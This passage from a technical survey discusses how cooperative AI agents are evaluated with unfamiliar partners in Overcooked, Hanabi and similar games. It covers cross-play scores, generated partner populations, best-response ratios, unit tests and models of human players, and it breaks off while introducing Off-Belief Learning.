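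For two implementations *k* and *m*, the *cross-implementation* score averages the returns of all 8 × 8 pairings between their runs. The researchers compared the average of these scores with the average inter-seed score inside each implementation:

| Pairing | Average score | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Different seeds, same implementation | 4.89 | 4.61 to 5.17 |
| Different implementations | 4.85 | 4.75 to 4.94 |

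Changing the implementation as well as the seed lowered scores barely more than changing the seed alone did. The intervals are wide enough that a loss of around 0.3 points, or 6%, would also fit the data. These results support using inter-seed cross-play as a shortcut for Other-Play in Yokai, at least when the implementations differ in ways like these.

Discarding half of the implementations seems fair, since a developer can test an agent in self-play before pairing it with any partner. But the conclusion then applies only to implementations that do well in self-play, and none of the remaining ones used the simplest type of network, which has no memory of earlier turns.

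A more serious limitation is that one team wrote all the versions. Independent teams might interpret the method differently. In Yokai, Other-Play works much better when training rotates the table than when it shuffles only the colours. Another team could easily have thought of the colours and missed the rotation, and the choice of symmetries probably matters much more than the number of layers. Wolski and colleagues didn't test what happens when teams choose different symmetries.

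Results from one game and one method can show that implementation details need not ruin coordination, but not that this holds for other methods. In Hanabi, for example, Forkel and colleagues found that agents trained with different entropy bonuses were almost perfectly compatible only when the bonuses were large enough and close to each other. Networks without memory needed much larger bonuses than those with memory. The description of a method that depends on such a setting has to include it, because developers who choose different values may end up with incompatible agents.

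Language models that write policies as code raise the same issue, because every run may respond to the same wording in the same way. Chirra and colleagues therefore worded the prompt differently for each run, while keeping the task and goal the same, and started each run in a new session without access to earlier work.

### Pairing agents from different methods

Real-world partners may not have been trained with the agent's method. Lucas and Allen proposed *inter-algorithm cross-play*, which pairs an agent with agents trained by other methods. Later studies, including *Improving Zero-Shot Coordination Performance Based on Policy Similarity* (2023) and the strategy-switching work of Ni and colleagues, distinguish it from cross-play between agents trained by the same method.

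For a method α and a pool of methods *C*, the score is the average return when an agent trained by α plays with agents trained by the other methods in *C*. Lucas and Allen used nine methods for two-player Hanabi. They calculated a separate score with partners from three self-play methods not designed for unfamiliar partners. The table shows four of the methods, including their own, Any-Play, which trains an agent with a partner that varies its style of play.

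| Training method | Self-play | Other runs of the same method | Other methods | Ordinary self-play methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAD with the extra task | 24.1 | 17.7 | 13.1 | 5.9 |
| The same with Other-Play | 24.1 | 22.1 | 13.1 | 5.6 |
| The same with Any-Play | 22.5 | 20.4 | 14.2 | 7.4 |
| Off-belief learning | 24.2 | 24.2 | 5.2 | 1.0 |

Adding Other-Play raised the inter-seed score by 4.4 points but did not change the score with other methods. Off-belief learning had no inter-seed gap, yet it did worst with agents trained by other methods. Its training leads every run to essentially the same policy, so other runs are hardly unfamiliar partners. Pairing them shows little about how an agent would respond to a partner that plays differently.

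These numbers depend heavily on the pool. Of the 104 agents that Lucas and Allen obtained from earlier studies, 74 used some version of SAD, as did all 24 Any-Play agents they trained themselves. Only five used off-belief learning, which isn't based on SAD. The off-belief agents were therefore paired mostly with agents that shared a method with each other but not with them. Lucas and Allen point out that SAD's own scores were poor, so being based on SAD may not have helped Any-Play. They also warn that scores from different pools aren't comparable.

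A low score also doesn't show which partner was at fault. The self-play agents in the last column use private codes that agents from separate runs of the same method often don't understand. An agent that has never seen those codes can hardly be expected to guess them in its first game.

Inter-seed compatibility is necessary for an agent meant to work with any competent stranger, because an agent from another run of its own training method is one such stranger. It isn't necessary for an agent that only has to work with one particular kind of partner. For example, an agent that waits for its partner to take the lead might suit a decisive person, although two such agents would wait for each other. In Lucas and Allen's tests, plain SAD agents scored 7.3 with agents trained by other methods but only 4.5 with agents from separate runs of their own method.

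Passing the inter-seed test isn't enough to show that a method will coordinate with unfamiliar partners, because its runs can share a convention that other partners don't, such as a rule for interpreting hints. Some Hanabi agents with nearly perfect inter-seed scores do badly with bots that imitate human play. An evaluator can use the test to reject methods early, before spending money on a wider set of partners. For methods that pass, partners whose habits don't come from the same training method are more informative.

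## Building partners that behave differently

Changing the random seed, reusing half-trained agents and letting a partner act at random are not good ways to get partners with different habits, though they are the easiest ways to get more test partners.

### Why new seeds, old checkpoints and random agents fall short

Training partners with different random seeds often produces the same behaviour. Wang and colleagues compared populations of Overcooked agents that were all trained with one method, MEP, but differed in their seeds, settings and network designs. They counted events in the agents' games, such as onions picked up and soups delivered, and found that the populations behaved much alike. An agent trained with one such population and tested with another therefore meets new partners that act much like those it trained with.

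Researchers still test agents with partners produced by the same procedure as the training partners. In *Adaptive Human-AI Coordination via Hierarchical Action Disentanglement* (2026), an agent trains with 16 partners that vary in style and skill, then is tested with 16 more.

In *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data* (2021), Strouse, McKee and colleagues used *checkpoints*, copies of an agent saved partway through training, to vary partners' skill in Fictitious Co-Play. But in *On the Pitfalls of Learning to Cooperate with Self Play Agents* (2024), Biswas, Guan and Kambhampati found that checkpoints don't represent human skill levels in Overcooked. Partly trained self-play agents behaved very differently from less skilled people and learned the game in a different pattern.

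One plausible reason is that a beginner understands the task from the start but is slow and clumsy, while a half-trained agent might carry onions perfectly but not have learned to use a plate. Pairing an agent with half-trained partners tests whether it can make up for a weak partner, which isn't the same as helping a beginner.

A partner that moves at random has no style or skill and rarely finishes anything, so the score mostly reflects how well the tested agent works alone. In Forced Coordination, where neither cook can serve a soup alone, nearly every agent would score close to zero with such a partner.

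How the partners are made can change the result. In *Benchmarking the Limits of In-Context Reinforcement Learning for Ad-Hoc Teamwork*, Jing, Li and colleagues (2026) tested two methods meant to adapt from recent play. In familiar kitchens, both did moderately better with new partners trained by reinforcement learning than with hand-written ones.

### How ZSC-Eval builds its partners

Wang and colleagues designed ZSC-Eval to produce partners with different preferences. The procedure has six steps:

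1. **Sample a reward.** The partner's reward is *r*_**w**(*s*, **a**) = *r*(*s*, **a**) + **w** · φ(*s*, **a**), where *r* is the game's own reward, φ records which events just happened, and **w** gives each event a weight. In Overcooked, for example, taking an onion from the dispenser can be worth −20, 0 or 10 extra points. At most three weights differ from zero.
2. **Train a pair.** The partner learns from this reward while a second agent, which receives only the ordinary game reward, learns to play with it. The second agent is an approximate best response to the first.
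3. **Discard hopeless pairs.** A candidate that can't deliver a single soup with its best response drops out. This left up to 194 candidates.
4. **Select a varied subset.** The program describes each best response by its event counts and looks for the partners whose best responses differ most.
5. **Add weaker versions.** For each selected partner, the program adds an earlier checkpoint with which the best response earns about half as much.
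6. **Train the final best responses.** These provide the reference scores for the test.

Each kitchen ends up with 20 or 30 partners. One might lose 20 points for each soup it delivers, so it fills pots and leaves the serving to its teammate. Another might lose points for picking up onions, so it serves the soup and leaves its teammate to fill the pots. An agent with a single fixed routine would probably fail with one of them.

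The fourth step compares best responses because partners can behave differently without requiring a teammate to adapt. For example, the same agent may work equally well with two partners who put their plates on different counters.

To measure variety, the program puts the dot product of every two best responses' event counts into a matrix and takes its determinant. For two best responses with event counts θ₁ and θ₂, the determinant is

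|θ₁|²|θ₂|² − (θ₁ · θ₂)².

Suppose the events counted are onions potted and soups delivered. Two best responses with counts of (10, 0) and (0, 10) give a determinant of 10,000, while (10, 0) and (9, 1) give only 100. The program samples many subsets, favouring those with large determinants, and keeps the best. The determinant is always zero when there are more partners than types of event, so the program can't choose more partners this way than there are types of event.

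*JaxAHT* (2026), a software library for ad hoc teamwork, notes that partners can behave almost identically and still have different best responses if those responses are brittle. It therefore also checked whether the partners' games looked different.

Selecting test partners from a pool can't add behaviours that the pool lacks. Yang and colleagues chose 12 partners from 60 candidates for each Overcooked kitchen, but from only 24 in a second game, so selection there can't have removed much duplication.

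### When training and test partners share a recipe

The idea of giving partners their own rewards comes from *Hidden-Utility Self-Play* (HSP), a training method that Yu, Gao and colleagues (2023) proposed in *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased*. They noticed that the agents in a self-play population all pursue the game's reward, while people may want something else.

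In a kitchen called Distant Tomato, onion soup is the efficient choice because tomato soup takes extra walking. Every partner in a Fictitious Co-Play population learned to cook only onions. When a person started a tomato soup, the agent trained with them ruined the soup by adding onions.

HSP trains partners with randomly weighted event rewards, removes near-duplicates, and adds an equal number of MEP agents that pursue the ordinary reward. The final agent trains with this pool of 36. Yu and colleagues tested it with scripted partners that differed from every agent in the pool. In the Distant Tomato kitchen, with a partner that only put tomatoes into pots, the HSP agent scored 278 points, while agents from three other methods scored between 16 and 23. Across ten combinations of script and kitchen, HSP was clearly ahead in seven and about level with the best rival in three.

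The scripted partners were a fairly independent test, although most of them favored handling a particular object, a preference that the event rewards also produce. HSP agents did less well with the scripted partner in *Who is Helping Whom?* and ignored that partner's onions.

Yu and colleagues also prove that for any fixed way of playing, there is a hidden reward under which a partner has no reason to play differently. A reward that is always zero meets this condition because it makes every way of playing equally good, so the proof gives little assurance that HSP can imitate every person who doesn't adapt. Which people HSP can prepare an agent for depends on the events and weights that the designers choose.

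ZSC-Eval makes its test partners in much the same way as HSP makes its training partners, and its software builds on HSP's code. The main differences are that ZSC-Eval selects partners by their best responses and limits the rewards to discourage strange behaviour. In Overcooked, HSP came first in 13 of the 27 comparisons across nine kitchens and three population sizes. MEP came first in eight, the next most.

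HSP may have won because it is the best method or because its agents had practised with this type of partner. It also came first when paired with people in one of two kitchens, so familiarity probably isn't the whole explanation, but the benchmark can't separate the two explanations. Wang and colleagues themselves warn against making training and test partners in the same way. *CooT* (Wang, Chuang and colleagues, 2025) has an even closer overlap, because it drew its training and test partners from a single pool of agents with event-based rewards.

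Simmons, De Ath and Everson (2026), in *Cognitively Constrained Partners for Zero-Shot Coordination in Real-Time Partitioned Control*, measured how well agents coordinate with partners made differently from those they trained with. In their version of the game Lunar Lander, one player controls the main engine and the other the side thrusters. They trained ten agents with each of four methods and tested them with new partners made by all four. Agents from population-based training averaged 278 points with partners made the same way as their training partners, and 35 fewer with the rest. Fictitious Co-Play agents averaged 280 points with partners made the same way as theirs, and 48 fewer with the rest.

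These drops overstate the effect of the recipe, because one of the four groups, partners with human-like reaction delays and limited perception, was hard for every agent. Based on the paper's averages, the drop without this group would be about 10 points for population-based training and a little over 20 for Fictitious Co-Play, so familiarity with the recipe still seems to help.

### Scoring an agent against the best response

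Partners with different skills make raw returns hard to compare. Wang and colleagues therefore use *Best-Response Proximity* (BR-Prox). For an agent π and test partners π₁, …, π_*n*, it is

BR-Prox = average over *j* of *J*(π, π_*j*) / *J*(BR(π_*j*), π_*j*),

where BR(π_*j*) is the best response to partner *j*.

| Partner | Agent's return | Best response's return | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 120 | 240 | 0.50 |
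| Weak | 72 | 80 | 0.90 |
| Mean | 96 | 160 | 0.70 |

The ratios show that the agent achieves only half the return possible with the strong partner but nearly all of the return possible with the weak one, even though its return is higher with the strong partner. Neither the mean return of 96 nor the mean ratio of 0.70 shows this difference, so an evaluator should report the ratio for each partner or type of partner.

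Ratios also change how much a mistake counts. Missing one 20-point soup lowers the ratio by 0.25 with the weak partner but by only 0.08 with the strong one. This weighting makes sense if every partner matters equally, but less sense if the aim is to deliver as many soups as possible.

An agent can play sensibly and still get a low ratio, because the best response had a whole training run to learn the partner's private conventions. In the Cat-Dog game, the best response to an Alice who signals with the light earns 10 points. A sensible Bob who doesn't know her code quits for 0.5 points, which gives him a ratio of 0.05.

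The reference score is also an estimate. If training finds a response that scores 200 points when 240 is possible, an agent that earns 120 gets a ratio of 0.60 instead of 0.50. *JaxAHT* shows that training does miss better responses in practice. Its developers trained a best response to each partner, tested each response with every partner, and kept the highest return as the reference. Some of the agents they later tested still beat it. The developers suspect that an agent trained with many partners learns skills that are hard to discover when training with only one difficult partner.

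They raised the references to the best returns seen so far. This prevents ratios above 1, but a strong new agent can then lower the scores of all earlier agents. An evaluator should therefore publish the references along with the ratios.

The interquartile mean that Wang and colleagues use can hide complete failures, as the Forced Coordination example showed. They also recommend reporting the range of the middle half, which leaves out the same failures. Reporting the share of partners with a ratio below, say, 0.2 would show them.

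### What the 2024 benchmark found

Wang and colleagues split the test partners at the median of their own scores and called the upper half experts. The methods they tested got lower ratios with experts than with weaker partners, and training with a larger population helped less with experts. The researchers suggest that the methods don't generate enough skilled partners with different styles to train with.

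That explanation is reasonable, but the metric may also contribute to the pattern. A weak partner leaves most of the work to its teammate, so any competent cook may score close to the best response. If best responses to weak partners are also harder to train, the reference scores will be too low and the ratios too high.

In the football drill, the partners received extra rewards or penalties for passing, catching the ball and shooting. Self-play agents scored 0.09 goals per game, while agents from the other six methods scored between 0.31 and 0.40. Comparing these figures with the BR-Prox scores suggests that even the best responses scored in only about half of the games.

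HSP had no clear advantage here, with a BR-Prox of 0.80 compared with 0.81 for TrajeDi, which trains a population to play in varied ways. The metric also includes teams with only one unfamiliar partner, in which copies of the tested agent fill the other places. Coordinating in such teams is probably easier than when every partner is unfamiliar.

These are results from 2024 for methods that already existed then, so they don't show how current agents would do.

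### Unit tests for unusual partners and situations

Even a varied population of partners may rarely produce the situation that makes an agent fail. To address this, Knott, Carroll and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Collaborative Agents*, borrowed the *unit test* from software engineering, where it checks that a program does the right thing in one specific case. They had first tried having people play with the agents, but people varied so much that clear results would have required a huge sample.

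They wrote their tests as follows:

1. List unusual situations in the kitchen and unusual ways for a partner to behave.
2. Turn each into a specific starting position with a specific partner, and define a response that any sensible player would recognise as right, with a time limit.
3. Make several versions with small changes, such as where the cooks stand, because trained agents can react differently to details that shouldn't matter.
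4. Watch the agents play, play with them, and add tests for any new failures.

An agent's score is the share of attempts in which it responds correctly. The full list has ten types of test in three groups, including these:

| Group | Situation | Correct response |
|---|---|---|
| States | A finished soup is on a counter | Pick it up and deliver it |
| States | The agent is holding an object it can't use | Put it down |
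| States | The counters hold an unlikely number of objects | Keep playing normally |
| Partners | The partner blocks a dispenser | Take the object from a counter |
| Partners | The agent is in the partner's way | Move aside |
| Partners, with memory | The partner stands still | Take over its work |
| Partners, with memory | The partner acts at random | Take over its work |

To check that the tests were fair, Knott and colleagues ran them on a hand-built planning program. It passed 86% of the state tests, 95% of the partner tests and 75% of the memory tests. The planner had no memory except for noticing when it was stuck, so an agent can evidently pass many of these tests without working out what kind of partner it has.

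They then tested three ways to make agents more robust: starting training games from positions in recorded human games, replacing the behaviour-cloned human model used as a training partner with a planner that reasons about its partner, and training with 20 human models instead of one. The baseline was an agent trained with one behaviour-cloned model. To compare the agents, they measured each one's average reward with 20 other human models, half cloned and half planners.

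| Change | Unit tests | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| Starting from positions in human games | Better in almost every group | Unchanged with cloned training partners, lower with planners |
| One planner instead of one cloned model | Better on states, but no better elsewhere | About the same |
| 20 cloned models instead of one | Better | Better |
| 20 planners instead of one | Mostly unchanged or worse | Mostly unchanged or worse |
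| Ten of each instead of 20 cloned models | About the same | Better |

A developer who looked only at average reward would have rejected the varied starting positions, although they made the agents more reliable in unusual situations. The developer would also have missed the planner's benefit on the state tests, though that benefit largely disappeared once training used varied starting positions. Knott and colleagues were surprised that using more planners didn't help and suspect that such a varied group was too hard to learn from.

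The last row is another case of a shared recipe, because the mixed population resembled the mixed group used to measure average reward. The gain in average reward came entirely from one of the four kitchens, and the unit tests showed no overall improvement.

Average reward can miss large differences between human models. With the comparison group, the best cloned models earned about 72 points and the planners fitted to human play earned about 78. But the cloned models passed only 21% of the state tests, while the planners passed 81%.

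None of the agents that Knott and colleagues trained scored above 65% on the tests. Even a perfect score wouldn't prove that an agent is robust, because nobody can list every unusual situation. The tests also leave out situations with more than one reasonable response, which are often the ones where two strangers have to coordinate. For example, if the partner is holding a plate, the agent should fetch an onion, but if the partner's hands are empty, either object could be right.

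### Breadth, cost and the designer's choices

| Approach | What varies | Main cost | Where the designer's bias enters |
|---|---|---|---|
| New seeds and checkpoints | Chance and stage of training | A training run per seed | The training method |
| Scripted partners | Any habit that someone can program | Programming for each game | Every rule the partner follows |
| Partners with event rewards | Preferences for listed events, and skill | Two agents to train for every candidate | The events and their weights |
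| Partners with human limits | Reaction time and perception | Training, and data on human limits | Which limits to include |
| Unit tests | Specific situations and partner behaviours | Expert time, but little computing | What counts as a reasonable response |

Event rewards cover many combinations with little effort, but leaving out an event affects every partner in the set. Wang and colleagues gave no reward or penalty for putting objects on counters, so none of their partners had a direct reason to clutter the kitchen. Such clutter was enough to stall the agents Carroll's team had put online. The state tests cover this behavior, as do the scripted partners that Yu and colleagues programmed to leave onions or plates everywhere.

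Unit tests have the opposite weakness because each covers only a brief episode. An agent can pass them all and still lose a little time on every soup, or get stuck after 300 timesteps in a way nobody predicted. Evaluating sustained coordination therefore also requires full games.

Simmons and colleagues object that event rewards reflect the designer's idea of how people differ. They instead gave their partners limits on reaction time and perception, based on published measurements of people. In a pilot study with 20 people, these partners played more like people than agents without such limits did, but they still differed from people about 3.5 times as much as two halves of the human group differed from each other. Slow reactions also can't represent a player's preference for tomatoes, and the designer still decides which limits to include.

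Designers can also misjudge variety. Knott and colleagues chose their planners' settings by hand to make the planners as different as possible, but agents trained with randomly chosen planners generally did better.

Each approach misses something, so it makes sense to combine them and report results for each separately. *JaxAHT* includes scripted, trained and human-derived partners, and no training method was best on every task. COLE, often the weakest method overall, did best with partners trained by ordinary reinforcement learning, which were probably similar to its own training population. A benchmark with only those partners would have made COLE look much better. At least one group of test partners should therefore come from a procedure that none of the competing methods used in training.

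## Using models of human players as partners

Researchers can build a test partner, called a proxy human, from recordings of people playing. Its habits don't come from any agent's training method, and every agent in a comparison gets the same partner. Wang and colleagues list nine Overcooked studies that used proxy humans, starting with Carroll and colleagues, and Zhang and colleagues still reported scores with them in November 2026. The way researchers build the proxy heavily affects how well those scores predict play with real people.

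### How Carroll and colleagues built their proxy human

They followed the same procedure in each of the five kitchens:

1. They recruited people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid jobs, and recorded them playing in pairs for about 1,200 timesteps.
2. They removed games that ended early and games with very low returns. That left about 16 games in most kitchens and 12 in Forced Coordination.
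3. They divided the games at random into two halves and split each game into two records, one for each player.
4. They trained five models on each half by behaviour cloning.
5. They added a rule that makes a model take a random action once it has been stuck in one position for three timesteps.
6. They picked one model from each half by hand. One became the training partner for their own agent, and the other became the proxy human that tested every agent.

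Each step could change the scores. The cutoff for removing weak games was roughly what one person could earn alone, such as 220 points in Cramped Room. Pairs below it include people who kept getting in each other's way, and a good teammate might have helped them most. Without their games, the proxy is probably a better cook than the average recruit, which raises every agent's score. The cutoff in Forced Coordination was 160, but it can't represent what one person could earn alone, because nobody can serve a soup alone there.

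After the split, each model had about eight games to learn from, or around 16,000 recorded actions once 15% of the data was set aside for checking. Because one model has to fit all the players in those games, it may end up playing like none of them. For example, if half the players circle the ring clockwise and half counterclockwise, the model may keep changing direction.

People also improve over 1,200 timesteps. The model has no memory and no clock, so it blends their clumsy early play with their practised later play. Its input includes the positions of only the nearest onion, plate and soup. A counter full of abandoned plates therefore produces much the same input as a counter with one plate, and the model can't respond to the clutter as a person would.

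The random action matters most for tests of sustained coordination. Without it, the models sometimes walked into each other repeatedly, which people wouldn't do for long. But the rule also helps agents that never give way get past blockages. If two cooks meet head-on and only one of the proxy's six possible actions clears the path, the proxy will choose that action after about six random tries, so the blockage lasts about nine timesteps. The same agent might lose much more time with a stubborn person.

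Carroll and colleagues chose the final models so that the proxy earned slightly more when paired with a copy of itself than the training partner did when paired with a copy of itself. They reasoned that a cloned model usually plays worse than the person it imitates, so the "real" human in the simulation should be the better player. The difference in skill between the two models is therefore a design choice, and a different pair could have made the agent trained with a human model look better or worse. The error bars don't include this uncertainty, because they come from retraining the agents while the proxy stays the same.

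### What the simulation found

Carroll and colleagues paired each agent with the proxy for games of 400 timesteps, in both starting positions. They trained every reinforcement-learning agent with five seeds and averaged the results of 100 games.

| Agent | Partner in training | Result with the proxy |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play | Its own copy | Far below its score with its own copy |
| Population-based training | Two other agents in a population of three | Much the same as self-play |
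| Plain imitation | None; the cloned training partner plays the game itself | Usually between self-play and the agent trained with a human model |
| Trained with a human model | The cloned training partner | Clearly better than self-play, but below the reference agent |
| Reference agent ("gold standard") | The test proxy itself | The highest |

The two kinds of agent that never trained with human data struggled even to match plain imitation. The reference agent scored much higher with the same slow proxy, so the proxy's lack of skill can't fully explain why the other two scored lower.

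When the agent trained with a competent human model from the start, it tended to let the model do the cooking and never learned to play well. In every kitchen except Forced Coordination, Carroll and colleagues therefore started the agent in self-play and gradually replaced the copy of itself with the human model.

The gap between this agent and the reference agent shows how much an imperfect human model hurts performance. The effect was more dramatic for a planning program, which did well when it had an exact copy of the proxy's policy. When it planned with the other cloned model, the pair often got stuck in a loop for the rest of the game and earned little or nothing. All the players in that test chose their actions without randomness, which makes loops more likely. Even so, the two cloned models differed enough to ruin the plan, although they were built the same way from the same set of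 recordings.

### Why the result may not carry over to people

The training partner and the test proxy are both cloned from players recruited on the same site, and they share an input format, a network type and a rule for getting unstuck. An agent that trains with one of them can learn about people, but it can also learn the quirks of cloned models. Both kinds of knowledge help in the test, and self-play agents gain neither. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that the training partner probably resembles the proxy more than it resembles a real person.

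The proxy also can't learn to plan around a rigid agent, as people did. Carroll and colleagues suspect that this learning helps self-play agents most, because their habits are the hardest to understand at first. They also suspect it partly explains why the differences were smaller with real people. A proxy that can't learn may therefore make a rigid agent look worse than it would with a patient human.

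The proxy plays poorly in two kitchens, Forced Coordination and Counter Circuit. When paired with copies of themselves, most of the cloned models did much worse than an average person in these two kitchens, but about as well in the first three. Forced Coordination had the fewest recordings, but Counter Circuit had 15, so a shortage of data is probably not the only reason. If an agent scores low with the proxy in either kitchen, the proxy's poor play may be as much the cause as the agent's teamwork.

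Finally, an agent can exploit the proxy's mistakes. A cloned model learns what people do in the positions they reach. If even 1% of its moves were ones no person would make, only about 2% of 400-timestep games (0.99⁴⁰⁰) would be free of them. Each such move can lead to positions that no recording covers, where the model is even less reliable. An agent that trains for millions of timesteps can find positions where these errors earn points. The reference agent has the best opportunity to do this because it trains with the test proxy itself. If this inflates its score, every other agent looks further from ideal teamwork than it really is.

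Carroll and colleagues have a good reply to much of this. Their crude model still helped when the partners were real people. They also found that both cloned models predicted people's actions in games with the agents fairly well, while the self-play agents predicted them poorly.

That is a strong defence of the human model as a *training* partner, which only has to resemble people more closely than a copy of the agent does. A test partner has to meet a higher standard, because evaluators use it to choose between agents that may all be fairly good.

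### Where the proxy misses a difference

Yu and colleagues tested four newer methods with Carroll's proxies. Each cell gives the average return in the first and second starting positions, and the second column gives the best results they could find in earlier papers.

| Kitchen | Best earlier result | Fictitious Co-Play | MEP | TrajeDi | HSP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric Advantages | 141 / 85 | 283 / 204 | 292 / 203 | 289 / 194 | 300 / 217 |
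| Coordination Ring | 93 / 107 | 161 / 161 | 162 / 164 | 151 / 142 | 160 / 161 |
| Counter Circuit | 55 / 56 | 96 / 93 | 109 / 111 | 60 / 54 | 107 / 107 |

The largest improvements came from better implementations of existing methods. Fictitious Co-Play dates from 2021, yet this version of it beat every earlier result, in one case more than doubling it. So even when different papers use the same proxy, their scores can't show which method is better unless the implementations are also comparable.

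In Counter Circuit, HSP and MEP were practically tied when paired with the proxy, but with human partners HSP earned significantly more than the other methods and passed onions across the central counter more often. In Asymmetric Advantages, HSP led with the proxy, but all the methods did about equally well with people. Only about 12 people played in each kitchen, so the human results are not very precise either.

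Yu and colleagues blame the proxies because, in a comparison of recorded games, the cloned models covered only a narrow part of the range of human play. If a proxy rarely uses the central counter, an agent that is good at passing onions gets little credit for it. The proxies also can make only onion soup, so they can't be used to test whether an agent will help someone who would rather cook tomatoes.

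### How little five ranks can establish

A proxy for human players may only need to rank the agents in the right order, even if it doesn't reproduce human scores. Wang and colleagues tested this for ZSC-Eval, their set of partners with different preferences. They had 145 people play with seven agents in two kitchens, and published rankings for five of the methods. The table compares how the methods rank by average return with each type of partner. The last column is Spearman's rank correlation with the human results, where 1 means the same order and −1 the reverse.

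| Kitchen | Partners | HSP | MEP | Fictitious Co-Play | COLE | Self-play | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordination Ring | People | 3 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | |
| | Proxy human | 2 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 0.90 |
| | ZSC-Eval | 2 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 0.90 |
| | Self-play agents | 4 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 5 | 0.70 |
| Counter Circuit | People | 1 | 3 | 2 | 4 | 5 | |
| | Proxy human | 3 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 0.60 |
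| | ZSC-Eval | 1 | 3 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 1.00 |
| | Self-play agents | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 5 | 0.10 |

Wang and colleagues conclude that ZSC-Eval comes closest to human evaluation. But it produced the same ranking as the proxy in Coordination Ring, and its advantage over the proxy comes entirely from Counter Circuit, where the proxy swapped HSP and MEP.

For five methods, the correlation is

*r*ₛ = 1 − Σ*d*²/20,

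where *d* is the difference between a method's two ranks. Swapping first and third place gives Σ*d*² = 2² + 2² = 8, which lowers the correlation from 1.00 to 0.60. HSP and MEP were only a few points apart in Yu and colleagues' tests with the proxy. If they were equally close here, a slightly different set of training runs could have reversed them.

Five methods can be ranked in 120 ways. Of these rankings, 21 reach a correlation of at least 0.60 and five reach at least 0.90, so a random ranking would do so 17.5% and 4% of the time, respectively. The proxy's result in Counter Circuit could therefore be due to chance.

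Even the high correlations are partly due to self-play, which came last with every type of partner in both kitchens. Without self-play, the proxy's correlations fall to 0.80 and 0.20, and ZSC-Eval's are 0.80 and 1.00. So the proxy can identify a method that fails badly with unfamiliar partners, but this experiment provides little evidence that it can rank the better methods.

Recruiting more people would make each method's human score more precise, but there would still be only five methods to rank. Ranks also don't show whether one method leads another by one point or a hundred. It would be more informative to report the differences in return with confidence intervals, and to recalculate the human ranking many times with randomly resampled participants. If HSP and MEP often changed places across the resamples, the proxy's reversal of the two should not be counted as an error.

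One reason to take the swap seriously is that Yu and colleagues, who had different participants, also found that HSP did better with people in Counter Circuit than its score with the proxy would suggest. The same pattern in two studies is better evidence of a fault in the proxy than either correlation.

### Bots trained on human Hanabi games

Hanabi has far more human data than Overcooked. In *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge*, Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues (2025) collected 101,096 two-player games and 46,525 three-player games from hanab.live, a website where people play Hanabi. At around 65 moves per game, the two-player games alone contain more than six million moves, about 400 times as many actions as each Overcooked model had.

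They first trained models by behaviour cloning, and even with so much data the models were brittle. They then improved them by self-play, with a penalty for departing from the cloned model. The combined training loss is

*L* = (1 − λ) *L*_self-play + λ *D*(π_clone, π_bot),

where *D* measures how much the two policies' action probabilities differ, and λ, between 0 and 1, sets the strength of the penalty. Without the penalty, self-play produced weak players or ones that didn't fit with human play. The challenge uses two bots for each number of players.

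| | Two-player bots | Three-player bots |
|---|---|---|
| Games the cloned models scored zero in | 11% and 18% | 76% and 66% |
| Games the final bots scored zero in | 0.10% and 0.04% | 0.34% and 0.20% |
| Final bots' average score with their own copies | 22.55 and 22.97 | 20.88 and 21.21 |
| Share of human moves the final bots predicted | 63% and 63% | 43% and 44% |

The two-player bots predicted human moves slightly less accurately than the cloned models did, by 3 and 8 percentage points, but they ruined far fewer games. That seems a good tradeoff for a test partner, because a game that the partner ruins by itself reveals little about the agent.

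Dizdarević and colleagues also found that bots and people gave hints at similar rates. When they had a token to spend, the two-player bots gave a hint on 45% and 48% of turns, and people on 47%. Bots and people also knew nearly the same amount about the cards they played. But similar averages don't show that the hints mean the same thing. In the Cat-Dog game, for example, two players with opposite codes turn on the light equally often.

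Predicting moves is a better check because it compares choices in the same position. But those positions come from games between people who follow the same conventions, and an unfamiliar agent can create positions that would never come up in such games. *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates* (2025) raises this problem for agents trained on human data. It adds that these agents probably don't capture what happens when a person loses trust in a teammate and changes strategy or stops trying. The challenge bots can remember and respond to earlier moves, but their recordings contain little about partners who ignore the conventions. Dizdarević and colleagues acknowledge that the real test is to have people play with the bots, and leave it to future work.

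To keep agents from learning to exploit the bots, they host the bots on their own server, require researchers to register an evaluation in advance, and allow 1,000 games per registration. Anyone can train with a smaller public set of 3,079 human games. An agent trained with a clone built from the public two-player games scored 19.41 with the bots. An agent trained the same way with clones built from the full dataset scored 22.59, almost as much as the bots' average of 22.76 with copies of themselves. The bots also started as clones built from the full dataset, so this second agent had an advantage much like that of Carroll's reference agent.

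The challenge reports medians as well as averages, which is useful in a game where a team can suddenly lose all its points. Agents trained with Other-Play had a median score of 19 with the two-player bots but an average of 13.91. At least half of the games therefore went reasonably well, while the rest averaged less than 9 points.

### A bot that follows written rules

Players on hanab.live use the *H-group conventions*, a large collection of agreed techniques that they learn in levels and combine as they like. The Will-Hanabi bot, which the Hanabi community developed, follows these conventions as explicit rules. Chirra and colleagues set it to Level 1, which covers the most basic conventions.

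At this level, a player's oldest card without a hint is the "chop", the card they will discard next. A hint normally means that the partner should play a particular card, and further rules determine which one. But if someone hints "5" and the 5 is on the chop, the hint means that the partner should keep the card. A player who doesn't know this may play the 5 far too early and lose the team a life. If a player discards from a different position, the bot will protect the wrong cards.

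Chirra and colleagues paired several kinds of trained agents with both types of bot. None of these agents had seen the conventions.

| Training method | Own copy | Other runs of the same method | Challenge bots | Will-Hanabi bot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary self-play | 24.53 | 15.63 | 13.60 | 3.96 |
| Self-play with high entropy | 24.48 | 24.43 | 11.64 | 4.41 |
| Off-Belief Learning, level 4 | 24.12 | 23.76 | 19.70 | 5.19 |
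| Off-Belief Learning, level 6 | 24.35 | 24.32 | 14.92 | 5.56 |

The high-entropy agents worked almost perfectly with agents from other runs, but with the challenge bots they scored about two points lower than ordinary self-play agents. The ordinary agents' scores varied so much that this difference could be due to chance.

### How Off-Belief Learning works

Off-Belief Learning, the method that solved the Cat-Dog game, builds conventions up from the literal meaning of each move. Training starts from a reference policy π₀ that acts at random, and proceeds in levels:

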